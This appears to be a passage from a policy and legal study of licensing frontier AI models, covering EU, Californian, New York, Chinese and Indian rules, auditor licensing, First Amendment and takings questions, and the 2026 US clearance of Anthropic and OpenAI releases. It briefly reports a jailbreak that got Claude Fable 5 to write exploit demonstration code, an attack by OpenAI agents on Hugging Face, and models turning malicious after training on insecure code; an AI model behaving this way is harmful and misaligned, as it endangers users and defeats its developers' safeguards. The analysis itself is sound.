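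The order let officials learn about a dangerous model while it was still in training, which almost no other American rule has done, but it gave them no power to act on the information. If a report had shown that a model could help an amateur make a weapon, the Commerce Department could only have tried to persuade the company to act or looked for authority in another law. The Defense Production Act's general penalty for willful failure to comply, a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, applied to failing to report and not to developing a model recklessly.

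### Notification in the European Union

The EU AI Act uses a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "systemic risk", meaning that it could do harm on a large scale. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Larkspur, the imaginary company whose 35-day run used 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would pass 10²⁵ on the third day, but because it planned the run, the two weeks would normally start before training did.

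Larkspur could argue that its model was an exception and posed no systemic risk. If the Commission rejected the argument, Larkspur would have to follow the rules for models with systemic risk, which require it to test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights. It would still not need anyone's consent to start selling the model.

These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model already on the market. Developers who signed a voluntary code of practice also promised to send the Commission a safety report before releasing a model. Officials may therefore have the evidence at about the time a licensing authority would want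 it, but developers do not have to wait for them to read it before releasing the model.

### California and New York

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a bill by Scott Wiener, a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Every developer of such a model must publish a report on it by the day of release. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Every three months, they must send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

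The quarterly summary covers models that the public may never see, which most rules tied to release would miss. But the developer writes the framework that the state will judge it by. Because California can sue a company for breaking its own promises, cautious lawyers might advise companies to make fewer of them. A company that weakens its framework must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, which at least gives outsiders a chance to object.

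New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and amended the following spring, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that ban and brought the law closer to California's. They also added registration, which requires large developers to file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement identifies the developer and its owners and provides contact details, but it gives the office no evidence that a model is safe.

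| Rule | Which developers | Main deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological models | Quarterly, under a rule never made final | $10,000 or a year in prison |
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Two weeks after crossing the threshold or knowing it will | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |
| SB 53, California | Above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Report by release; serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
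| RAISE Act, New York | Similar to California's | Serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### India asks for permission and changes its mind

India briefly went further when its technology ministry issued an advisory on March 1, 2024, telling online platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indian users any AI model that was unreliable or still being tested. Platforms also had to label such models as fallible and report on their compliance within 15 days. The advisory followed an outcry over the answer Google's Gemini gave when asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

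This was on its face a licensing requirement, and a very broad one, since every language model is unreliable to some degree. The ministry set no compute threshold or test, and no deadline for its own reply. Founders and investors protested, and within days a minister said the rule was meant for large platforms, not start-ups. On March 15 the ministry issued a new advisory that no longer required permission or a compliance report but still required labels.

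The ministry had also acted without a new law, and lawyers doubted that an advisory could create such a duty. The episode is better evidence about the problems of licensing nearly everything at once, with nobody ready to review the applications, than about licensing frontier models.

### China's filing system

China's rules have proved much stricter than India's first advisory, though they sound milder. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 15, 2023, require a security assessment and a filing from any provider whose public service could influence opinion or mobilize people. A filing is ordinarily a kind of registration, but in practice provincial officials examine and test the model, the national internet regulator makes the final decision, and the company waits to appear on the published list before opening its service to the public. Baidu completed this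 process before opening its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to everyone on August 31, 2023. By the end of 2024, the regulator had accepted 302 services.

This is de facto licensing, and unlike most American licensing proposals, it sets a passing score. A February 2024 technical standard told companies how to carry out the assessment. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a sample it should answer. The second limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

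Such a score is easier to define when the main concern is forbidden speech. The standard lists 31 kinds of risk, starting with content that threatens state power or the socialist system, and an examiner can see at once whether a chatbot answered a banned question. Judging whether its advice would help somebody build a weapon takes far more work. The system also applies only once a model is offered to the public. A Chinese company can train a model of any size and use it internally without filing, so the process would do little against theft or a dangerous model kept in-house.

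A democracy that copied China's procedure would have to separate it from censorship, which might be difficult because the examiners decide what a model may say. But China has shown that officials can examine hundreds of AI services without stopping the industry.

### Licenses for the auditors

In 2026 American legislators proposed licensing private auditors instead of developers. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House bill, included a version of this idea. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire auditors certified by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing center.

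Jay Obernolte, who had called one big AI bill foolish in 2024, then introduced a narrower one with three Democrats and two fellow Republicans. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent it to committee on July 23. The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), places developers of models above 10²⁶ operations in three groups:

- All of them would have to publish a report on each new model by its release and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.
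- Large developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to register and publish a safety framework.
- Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed auditor.

Larkspur spent about $120 million on its run, so it would belong in the first group unless it had other large AI expenses. The thresholds would tend to exclude more developers over time. A new under secretary of commerce could raise them but not lower them, even though a run of a given size produces a more capable model each year.

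Under the registration clause, a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it had a current statement on file and had paid a fee. The statement would name the company, its main owners and three people to contact. Failing to file would cost $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is about 1 percent of what the smallest company in the group spends on AI annually. A court could also order the company to comply, but the company could satisfy the order by filing the form.

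The auditors, called independent verification organizations, would need a license. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff and how it would get a developer to correct faults. The under secretary could approve the plan only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate. She would have to revoke the license if the auditor misled her, lost its independence or kept using obsolete methods. She would also have to revoke it if models the auditor had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless the auditor had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

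If an auditor finds that a very large developer's safeguards are too weak, it sends its report to the developer and the under secretary on the same day. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do, and the auditor then has seven more days to say whether that is enough. The developer must also send the under secretary its own account within 30 days of getting the report. It can keep selling the model in the meantime. If the auditor believes that a catastrophe may be imminent, it has 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary, who could order a halt.

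The bill does not clearly require the developer to follow the auditor's advice in ordinary cases. It tells the under secretary to write rules on the "circumstances mandating corrective action", and those rules might make some advice compulsory. But a developer's lawyers would probably argue that Congress meant this phrase to cover only the auditors' own faults.

This arrangement suits a government with few experts. Third Way put CAISI's budget at $15 million, too little to assess frontier models systematically. The under secretary would judge a handful of auditing plans instead of every model, and competing auditors might invent better tests. But she would still have to know what a good test looks like. Under the bill, a risk is acceptable when the model's expected benefits outweigh its expected catastrophic harm, which nobody knows how to calculate. This leaves the hardest question in licensing,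 what an applicant should have to prove, which auditors would now have to answer in their applications.

Independence is the other difficulty, because the developer would choose its auditor. Boeing employees checked Boeing's planes for the government, and an outside firm that depends on one rich client may not be much more willing to challenge it. In 2026, for example, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article that Sen. Jerry McNerney's office republished, reports that the work used about $400,000 in computing credits. OpenAI provided the credits free, and the investigators relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. This does not make METR's findings wrong, but it suggests how much a truly independent audit might cost, since somebody else would have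 to pay for the computing and perhaps supply the model.

The bill would also protect licensed auditors from lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim could win only by showing willful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Few firms might take the work without some protection, because one claim could bankrupt them. But under this standard, a merely careless auditor would risk little beyond losing its license.

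### California's voluntary version

Governor Newsom signed two laws on auditors on September 9, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text of the first, which gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to work out how it will designate independent verification organizations. An applicant must show that it has the right experts and that the companies it assesses don't control it. A designated organization may charge those companies market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency can suspend or end a designation for reasons such as conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity.

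No developer has to hire one of these organizations. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary. A developer might still want an audit because a court can consider it as evidence in a lawsuit over harm, although it would not settle the case. This incentive is much weaker than the similar one in Scherer's 2016 plan, in which a certificate would have changed what the victim had to prove. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have created a commission to write minimum standards for audits and more demanding ones for safety.

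The second law makes registration compulsory for auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of whether an AI system's controls meet state law without being on a public registry, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The agency can investigate misconduct and remove an auditor from the registry, which would end its business in this field and so comes close to revoking a license. A 2025 version barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit. In 2025 the agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on the program, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

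### What each rule would need to become a license

The registration clauses would be the easiest to turn into licensing rules, at least in terms of drafting. The FRONTIER Act already forbids large developers from operating without a current statement on file, so Congress could create a license by changing "filed" to "approved". But the office would be basing its decisions on the owners' names. It would need safety evidence, people able to judge it, a standard, a deadline and an appeals process. New York's registry has the same gap, and a state office would have even more trouble hiring the experts.

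The European system is closer to licensing, because the Commission can already demand evidence, fine a developer and withdraw a model. But it doesn't require developers to get approval before release. European legislators could add that requirement by making developers wait until the Commission had accepted their safety reports. They would then have to decide what happens if the Commission is late, and whether a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover more models than the Commission could examine.

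Licensed auditors look like the most promising route in the United States. The FRONTIER Act would create a group of auditors to examine the largest developers at least every six months, with access to their staff, records and systems. Congress could later forbid those developers to release a model without a favorable audit, as one version of SB 1047 would have done. The auditor's opinion would then work as a permit, and a developer that disliked it would have an incentive to look for a more lenient auditor. A licensing law could prevent this by having the government assign the auditors and leaving the final decision to an official whom a court can overrule.

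California's auditors are much further from that point, because no developer has to give them access. Their designation could still be useful later, since a legislature that decided to require audits would already have people to do them.

A registry could also become a licensing system without a vote if officials delayed filings, as they could delay tests under S. 2938. A legislature that wants only a registry could prevent this by making each filing valid on the day it arrives.

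## Whether US law allows a license to train or release a model

If an agency refused a developer a license, the developer would probably sue. It could argue that the licensing requirement restricts speech, that Congress never gave the agency the power to require a license, or that the refusal took its property without payment. By late 2026 no court had ruled on these arguments in an AI licensing case, because Congress had not passed a licensing law. Older cases about films, encryption and power plants suggest how judges would approach the arguments.

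### The film censor's license

The First Amendment bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. Judges are most suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from speaking instead of punishing them afterward. Requiring a license to publish something is a prior restraint.

The leading case on such licenses is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required theaters to submit films to a board of censors. A Baltimore theater owner named Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it, and the state convicted him, although it admitted that the board would have licensed the film. The justices reversed the conviction. They did not forbid film licensing, but they required these safeguards:

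- The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film.
- Within a short, fixed time, the censor must either grant the license or go to court to stop the showing.
- The courts must reach a final decision promptly.

Maryland's board had no deadline, and theater owners had to bring the lawsuit themselves. In one earlier case, the first court ruling took four months. Two justices wanted to end film censorship altogether, but Maryland added the safeguards to its law and kept licensing films until 1981, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland*.

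The first safeguard conflicts with the main idea behind most AI licensing plans, which is that the applicant carries the burden of proof. Under the *Freedman* rule, an agency in doubt would have to grant the license or persuade a judge. Romney's bill, which included a veto, came closer to that rule than the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill.

The Supreme Court does not demand these safeguards for every permit. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it let Chicago require permits for large park gatherings without providing the safeguards, because the city did not judge what people planned to say. The city still needed clear standards that a court could use to review a refusal. The *Freedman* test therefore applies to an AI license only if the license restricts speech and depends on what that speech contains.

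### Code, weights and outputs

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an export license to publish it. Later rules counted posting such a program on the internet as an export if foreigners could get it. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him 2–1 in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999).

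The case concerned source code, the text programmers write and read, which a computer then translates into instructions it can run. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it also operates a computer, but the majority did not think this removed its protection.

The judges then found that the license was an unlawful prior restraint. Officials could refuse any export they considered inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but could avoid that limit by referring the application to the president, who had no deadline. An applicant who was refused could not challenge the decision in court.

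This decision gives AI developers only limited support. The majority stressed that it was not holding that all software is expressive. The dissenting judge thought encryption code was more like a tool, since most people want to use it rather than read it. The IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* records that the court later withdrew the opinion, so it is not binding. But its objections to vague standards and missing deadlines came from Supreme Court cases that are still binding. Those objections remain relevant to export licensing, which officials used against a released AI model in the summer of 2026.

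Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms used to train a model, because engineers write them in human-readable code and discuss them with each other. They think it likely does not protect the weights, because people don't discuss trillions of numbers individually. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs, and read *Bernstein* as denying protection to object code. But the judges in that case ruled only on source code, so it gives the comparison little support.

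The dissenter argues more persuasively that people who download weights usually want to run the model. But some researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and a court might protect those researchers while allowing limits on a commercial release. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any license for them. This is sensible because protections such as a deadline and a right of appeal would burden the government much less than losing the whole law in court.

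The case for protecting a model's outputs is stronger. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat them as the user's speech, though not the model's. The First Amendment also protects people's right to receive information, even foreign propaganda. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

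### Could approval regulation survive?

Mark and Scher compare approval regulation with a plan to classify dangerous AI research. Under the Atomic Energy Act, some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. A similar rule for AI would forbid publication outright, so the government would have to show that publishing would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

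The government failed that test in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a judge did stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. The judge had evidence of what a hydrogen bomb could do. Mark and Scher point out that nobody has demonstrated comparable destruction by AI.

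They think approval regulation has a better chance, because it offers a way to get permission. They would require clear standards, prompt decisions, and court review, and would make the government justify each refusal. They also note that courts have often upheld limits on software because of what the software does. In 2001, for example, an appeals court accepted that computer code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

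If a court found an AI safety test content-neutral, the government would have to show that the test substantially served an important interest. Mark and Scher expect the government to succeed. But a test of whether a model gives instructions for a biological weapon may depend on content. The government would then need a compelling interest and a narrowly written rule, a much harder standard to meet. For this standard, Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups. The government did not have to prove that those groups were about to attack the United States.

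Critics can answer that a language model is unlike a program for unlocking DVDs because its function is to produce language. An agency tests the model largely by reading what it writes, and a developer passes the test by training the model to write differently. That training can also affect answers on other subjects. Researchers found that teaching models to write insecure code sometimes made them give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. A license meant to prevent weapons advice could therefore change a model's answers about politics, even if no official intended it.

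The power this gives officials is an even bigger problem. The 2024 model bill's test of whether a model was "robustly aligned" is vague enough to let an official refuse a license to a company the government disliked. A recent case suggests this worry is realistic. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports an August 2026 decision by Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. After Anthropic refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk.

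Lin accepted that the government deserves deference on national security. But she found that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticizing them, and ruled that they had violated its rights to free speech and due process. This was not a licensing case, and Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California* notes that the government could appeal. In a related case, a Washington appeals court had refused Anthropic emergency relief, citing deference to military decisions. Still, if the same officials had controlled a release license, they could have delayed Anthropic's next model and cited safety.

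Courts may be more tolerant of rules that only require disclosure. In March 2026 a federal judge in California, hearing a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI, concluded that a state law requiring developers to publish a summary of their training data likely did not violate the First Amendment because it gave consumers information about a product, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). The ruling helps defenders of transparency laws more than supporters of licensing, since the law did not require xAI to get permission to release its model.

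### What Congress would have to write

An agency can use only the powers that Congress or the Constitution gives it. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that courts would immediately block a compulsory permit system that a president created without a plausible statutory basis. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that a robust licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation, though existing laws might achieve some of its goals.

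Biden used the Defense Production Act to require reports on training runs. Mark and Scher doubt that the Act could support a license, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for defense. The government's power to collect information about a model does not allow it to stop the model's release.

A new law would also have to authorize licensing clearly. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied this doctrine to an environmental rule meant to move electricity generation away from coal. The EPA had relied on its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction", but the Court held that this phrase did not clearly authorize the agency to restructure the energy market. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024,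 so Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to licensing.

Two years later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the Court ended a forty-year-old practice in which judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means. If Congress told an agency to "take appropriate measures to make AI safe", and the agency used that phrase to require training licenses, the agency would probably lose in court. Congress should expressly let the agency refuse permission for training a model, offering access to it or publishing its weights, though it would not have to describe every test.

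A threshold that the agency may change is less risky, because Congress can still give agencies discretion within limits after *Loper Bright*. The law could set an initial threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and let the agency lower it, down to a stated minimum. The agency would have to support each change with evidence. A power to license "any other system the agency considers dangerous" would be much easier to challenge in court.

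Congress would have to make many choices about what to license and on what conditions. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), by RAND analyst Gregory Smith, describes separate licenses for hardware, training and deployment. It also suggests requiring only a deployment license but making it depend on how safely the developer trained the model. If Congress wants this, the law should explicitly state that the license can depend on training practices. Otherwise, a developer could argue that a power over releases does not cover earlier training.

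Smith wanted a regulator that could react quickly, in a "bold and flexible manner", but he acknowledged that the science of testing models was at an early stage. When tests are less certain, a bold regulator has to rely more on its own judgment, which courts distrust.

Ordinary procedure would also slow the agency down. Mark and Scher write that the White House can take up to 90 days to review a major proposed rule. The public then usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a second White House review can take another 90. That adds up to seven or eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. If efficiency triples each year, developers could reach the same capability with about half the computation by then.

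Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from these steps. Agencies can already skip public comment for "good cause", but a judge blocked the federal mask rule for travelers partly because health officials had misused that exception. Skipping comments also leaves an agency with less evidence to defend its rule if a developer claims the rule is arbitrary. Congress could avoid some of the delay by writing a formula for the threshold into the law, as Anderljung and colleagues suggested.

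### Refusal as a taking of property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. Mark and Scher note that a developer's spending on a model might support a claim for compensation, but they leave the analysis to others.

Suppose Larkspur spends $120 million training a model and the agency refuses to let the company release it. Larkspur still has the weights, so a court would probably apply the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). The court would weigh the company's financial loss, what the company could reasonably have expected when it invested, and the nature of the government's action. Larkspur's claim would be weak if the licensing law was already in force when training began, because the company would have known that the agency might refuse. The claim would also be weaker if Larkspur could use the model internally, or fix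 the problem and apply again.

A company that was already selling its model when Congress passed the law would have a stronger takings claim, but it could still lose. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a ban on selling eagle feathers was not a taking, even for traders who already owned some. The 2024 model bill avoided most of this problem by exempting existing systems.

Hawley and Blumenthal's testing program also raises the question of whether requiring developers to hand over weights takes their property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court held that trade secrets can be property. A pesticide maker that submitted data knowing how the government might use them had no takings claim, but it could have one if the government broke an explicit promise of secrecy. A testing law should therefore state exactly what officials may do with the weights.

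### Licenses to train, offer access and publish weights

A license to train above 10²⁶ FLOP would be the easiest of these to defend because the threshold depends on the number of operations, regardless of what the model later outputs. In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit distinguished export licenses for code from building permits, which courts do not normally treat as censorship even though an official could use the permit requirement to block a newspaper's printing plant. A training license looks more like a building permit, especially if its conditions concern security.

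A developer could reply that a language model needs chips as a newspaper needs ink. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used. Congress could weaken this argument by requiring a license for all very large training runs, including those for models that design proteins or control robots. It should also keep officials from judging the opinions in the training data.

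Requiring a license to offer access to a model would be harder to defend, because it affects what users can write and read, and because the tests examine the model's outputs. A judge might ask why the government can't wait, since a developer can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. The government could answer that nobody can take back weapons instructions that a user has already copied. That answer would support a short review of a few specific dangers better than it would support a general judgment about whether the model is good for society. A fixed deadline, a right to release the model if officials miss it, and a quick appeal would make the law safer still from legal challenge.

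A license to publish weights most resembles the one Bernstein challenged, since it controls what people may post on the internet. A researcher who publishes a modified model with a scientific paper would have a stronger speech claim than a company distributing a product. But the government's argument for checking models before release is also strongest here, since it cannot recall published weights.

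If no high-concern model could meet the standards, as Mowshowitz expected under the 2024 model bill, the license would in effect be a ban. Mark and Scher warn that outright bans come close to the kind of prior restraint that courts almost never allow. Courts would be more likely to uphold a license if some applicants could realistically get one, and if it covered only the weights, leaving researchers free to publish their papers and training code.

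## Federal clearance of model releases in the summer of 2026

The Trump administration controlled two model releases in June 2026 despite legal doubts about an AI license. Officials had no licensing law, so they used an export rule against Anthropic and made a request to OpenAI.

### Mythos and a canceled ceremony

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could exploit security holes in major operating systems and applications on its own. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but gave about 50 organizations access so that they could find and patch holes in their software. When the company planned to add another 70, the White House objected, citing national security and questioning whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing Mythos users and the government.

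After the announcement, Trump's officials began to consider having the Pentagon test models for safety before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). On May 5 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change of approach.

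Officials disagreed about how much power they needed. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that some wanted to see new models before release but not to block them. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, suggested approving models the way the FDA approves drugs, which would have let officials refuse a release.

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an executive order on May 21, then called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning and reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary review could become de facto licensing and let China take the lead. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of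 America's advantage.

Under the leaked draft, developers could have given the government access to a powerful model up to 90 days before release. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. If each model had spent 90 days with the government, officials would have been examining about six at a time, compared with about two under a 30-day limit.

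Trump's supporters were split. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed, and a few days earlier Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's movement had asked for mandatory testing.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a revised order with a 30-day limit on June 2. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented it as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the United States ahead in AI. Much of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the government's defense of its own computers. Section 3, on new models, gave officials 60 days to do two things.

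They had to develop a classified benchmark for a model's hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code security, would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". This is a capability threshold, the kind Altman had preferred in 2023, but it measures only one kind of danger, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing biological viruses would not be covered.

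Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its unfinished model was covered and, if so, give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The government would then help choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early. The public could wait much longer than 30 days, because that period comes before the release to partners and Trump set no limit on how long the partners would have the model to themselves.

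Section 3 ends with a disclaimer, already in the May draft, that the section does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This meant only that officials could not find a licensing power in that section, and Trump left their existing legal powers intact elsewhere in the order. He also stated that nobody could enforce the order in court, so a company could not have sued to enforce the disclaimer.

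Companies faced no penalty for staying out of the framework. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warned clients in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that those that did might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as a trusted partner.

### How an export rule took two models off the market

On June 9, a week after the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations working on cyber defense. Both used the same model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards. Government testers were among those who spent weeks before the launch trying to break those safeguards.

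At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter required the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. By the end of the evening, Anthropic was shutting off both models for everyone.

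Export controls normally restrict the sale of goods and technology abroad, but the law can also treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. The Commerce Department can use a private letter to require a license for an export that previously didn't need one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the most likely legal basis for the order as a 2018 export law that allows such letters for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often used these letters to stop chip companies from supplying particular Chinese customers.

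A chip company that gets such a letter can keep shipping to customers the letter doesn't cover. But Anthropic had offered Fable online to hundreds of millions of people and could not reliably check their nationality as they logged in. The order took effect immediately, and serving even one foreigner would have violated it. As a result, Americans also lost access to the model, although they were still legally allowed to use it.

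The method worked because people could reach the models only through Anthropic and its cloud partners. It may be less sweeping next time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality, and a company that did so could cut off foreigners and keep its American customers.

### The evidence and the way back

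The letter did not specify the danger, but officials told Anthropic that it concerned a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model already on sale. If these results are right, attackers lost almost no capability when Fable was withdrawn. Romney's 2024 bill would have rejected a comparison with rival frontier models, but a comparison with a small model is harder to dismiss. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the government published no evidence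 to counter them.

On June 26, Commerce allowed a set of American organizations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted all the controls. Fable returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Commerce had dropped its license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

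Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and work toward a shared industry standard. It also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, although it considered the underlying weakness minor. The new filter also blocked more of customers' harmless requests during ordinary programming.

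Anthropic observed that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily people could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first criterion. A published scale would have given the company and the department specific criteria to argue over in June.

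### OpenAI waits for GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day Commerce partly restored Mythos, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The company said the government had asked for the limited release after seeing the model's capabilities and OpenAI's plans, and that it had told officials which partners were taking part. Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available as quickly as it could.

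On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model the next day. The public had waited 13 days, much less than the FDA's median review of 11 months and less than the 60 days the 2024 model bill allowed for each permit. But OpenAI could not have told its customers on June 26 how long the wait would be.

The company had no known legal duty to wait. Altman had told senators in 2025 that prior approval would be disastrous, but a year later he accepted a very similar arrangement for one release. Other companies also cooperated. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

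### A framework for invited companies

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that information being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On August 4 officials went through the framework's contents with invited companies. These included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which had commented on a draft, as well as Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia.

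Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the main terms, citing people briefed on those meetings. A covered model must be closed, meaning its developer keeps the weights, have state-of-the-art capabilities, and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two criteria. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, and few employees could use it, with their access logged. Officials from several parts of the government would carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

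Excluding open models is hard to justify on safety grounds, because nobody can switch them off the way Anthropic switched off Fable. But the exclusion reduces the burden on small developers and researchers and avoids the strongest free speech objections. According to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, officials told companies at the same meeting that they might extend the framework to open models.

The administration told CAISI, the government's AI testing center, to pause its public reports on models while officials carried out the June order, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

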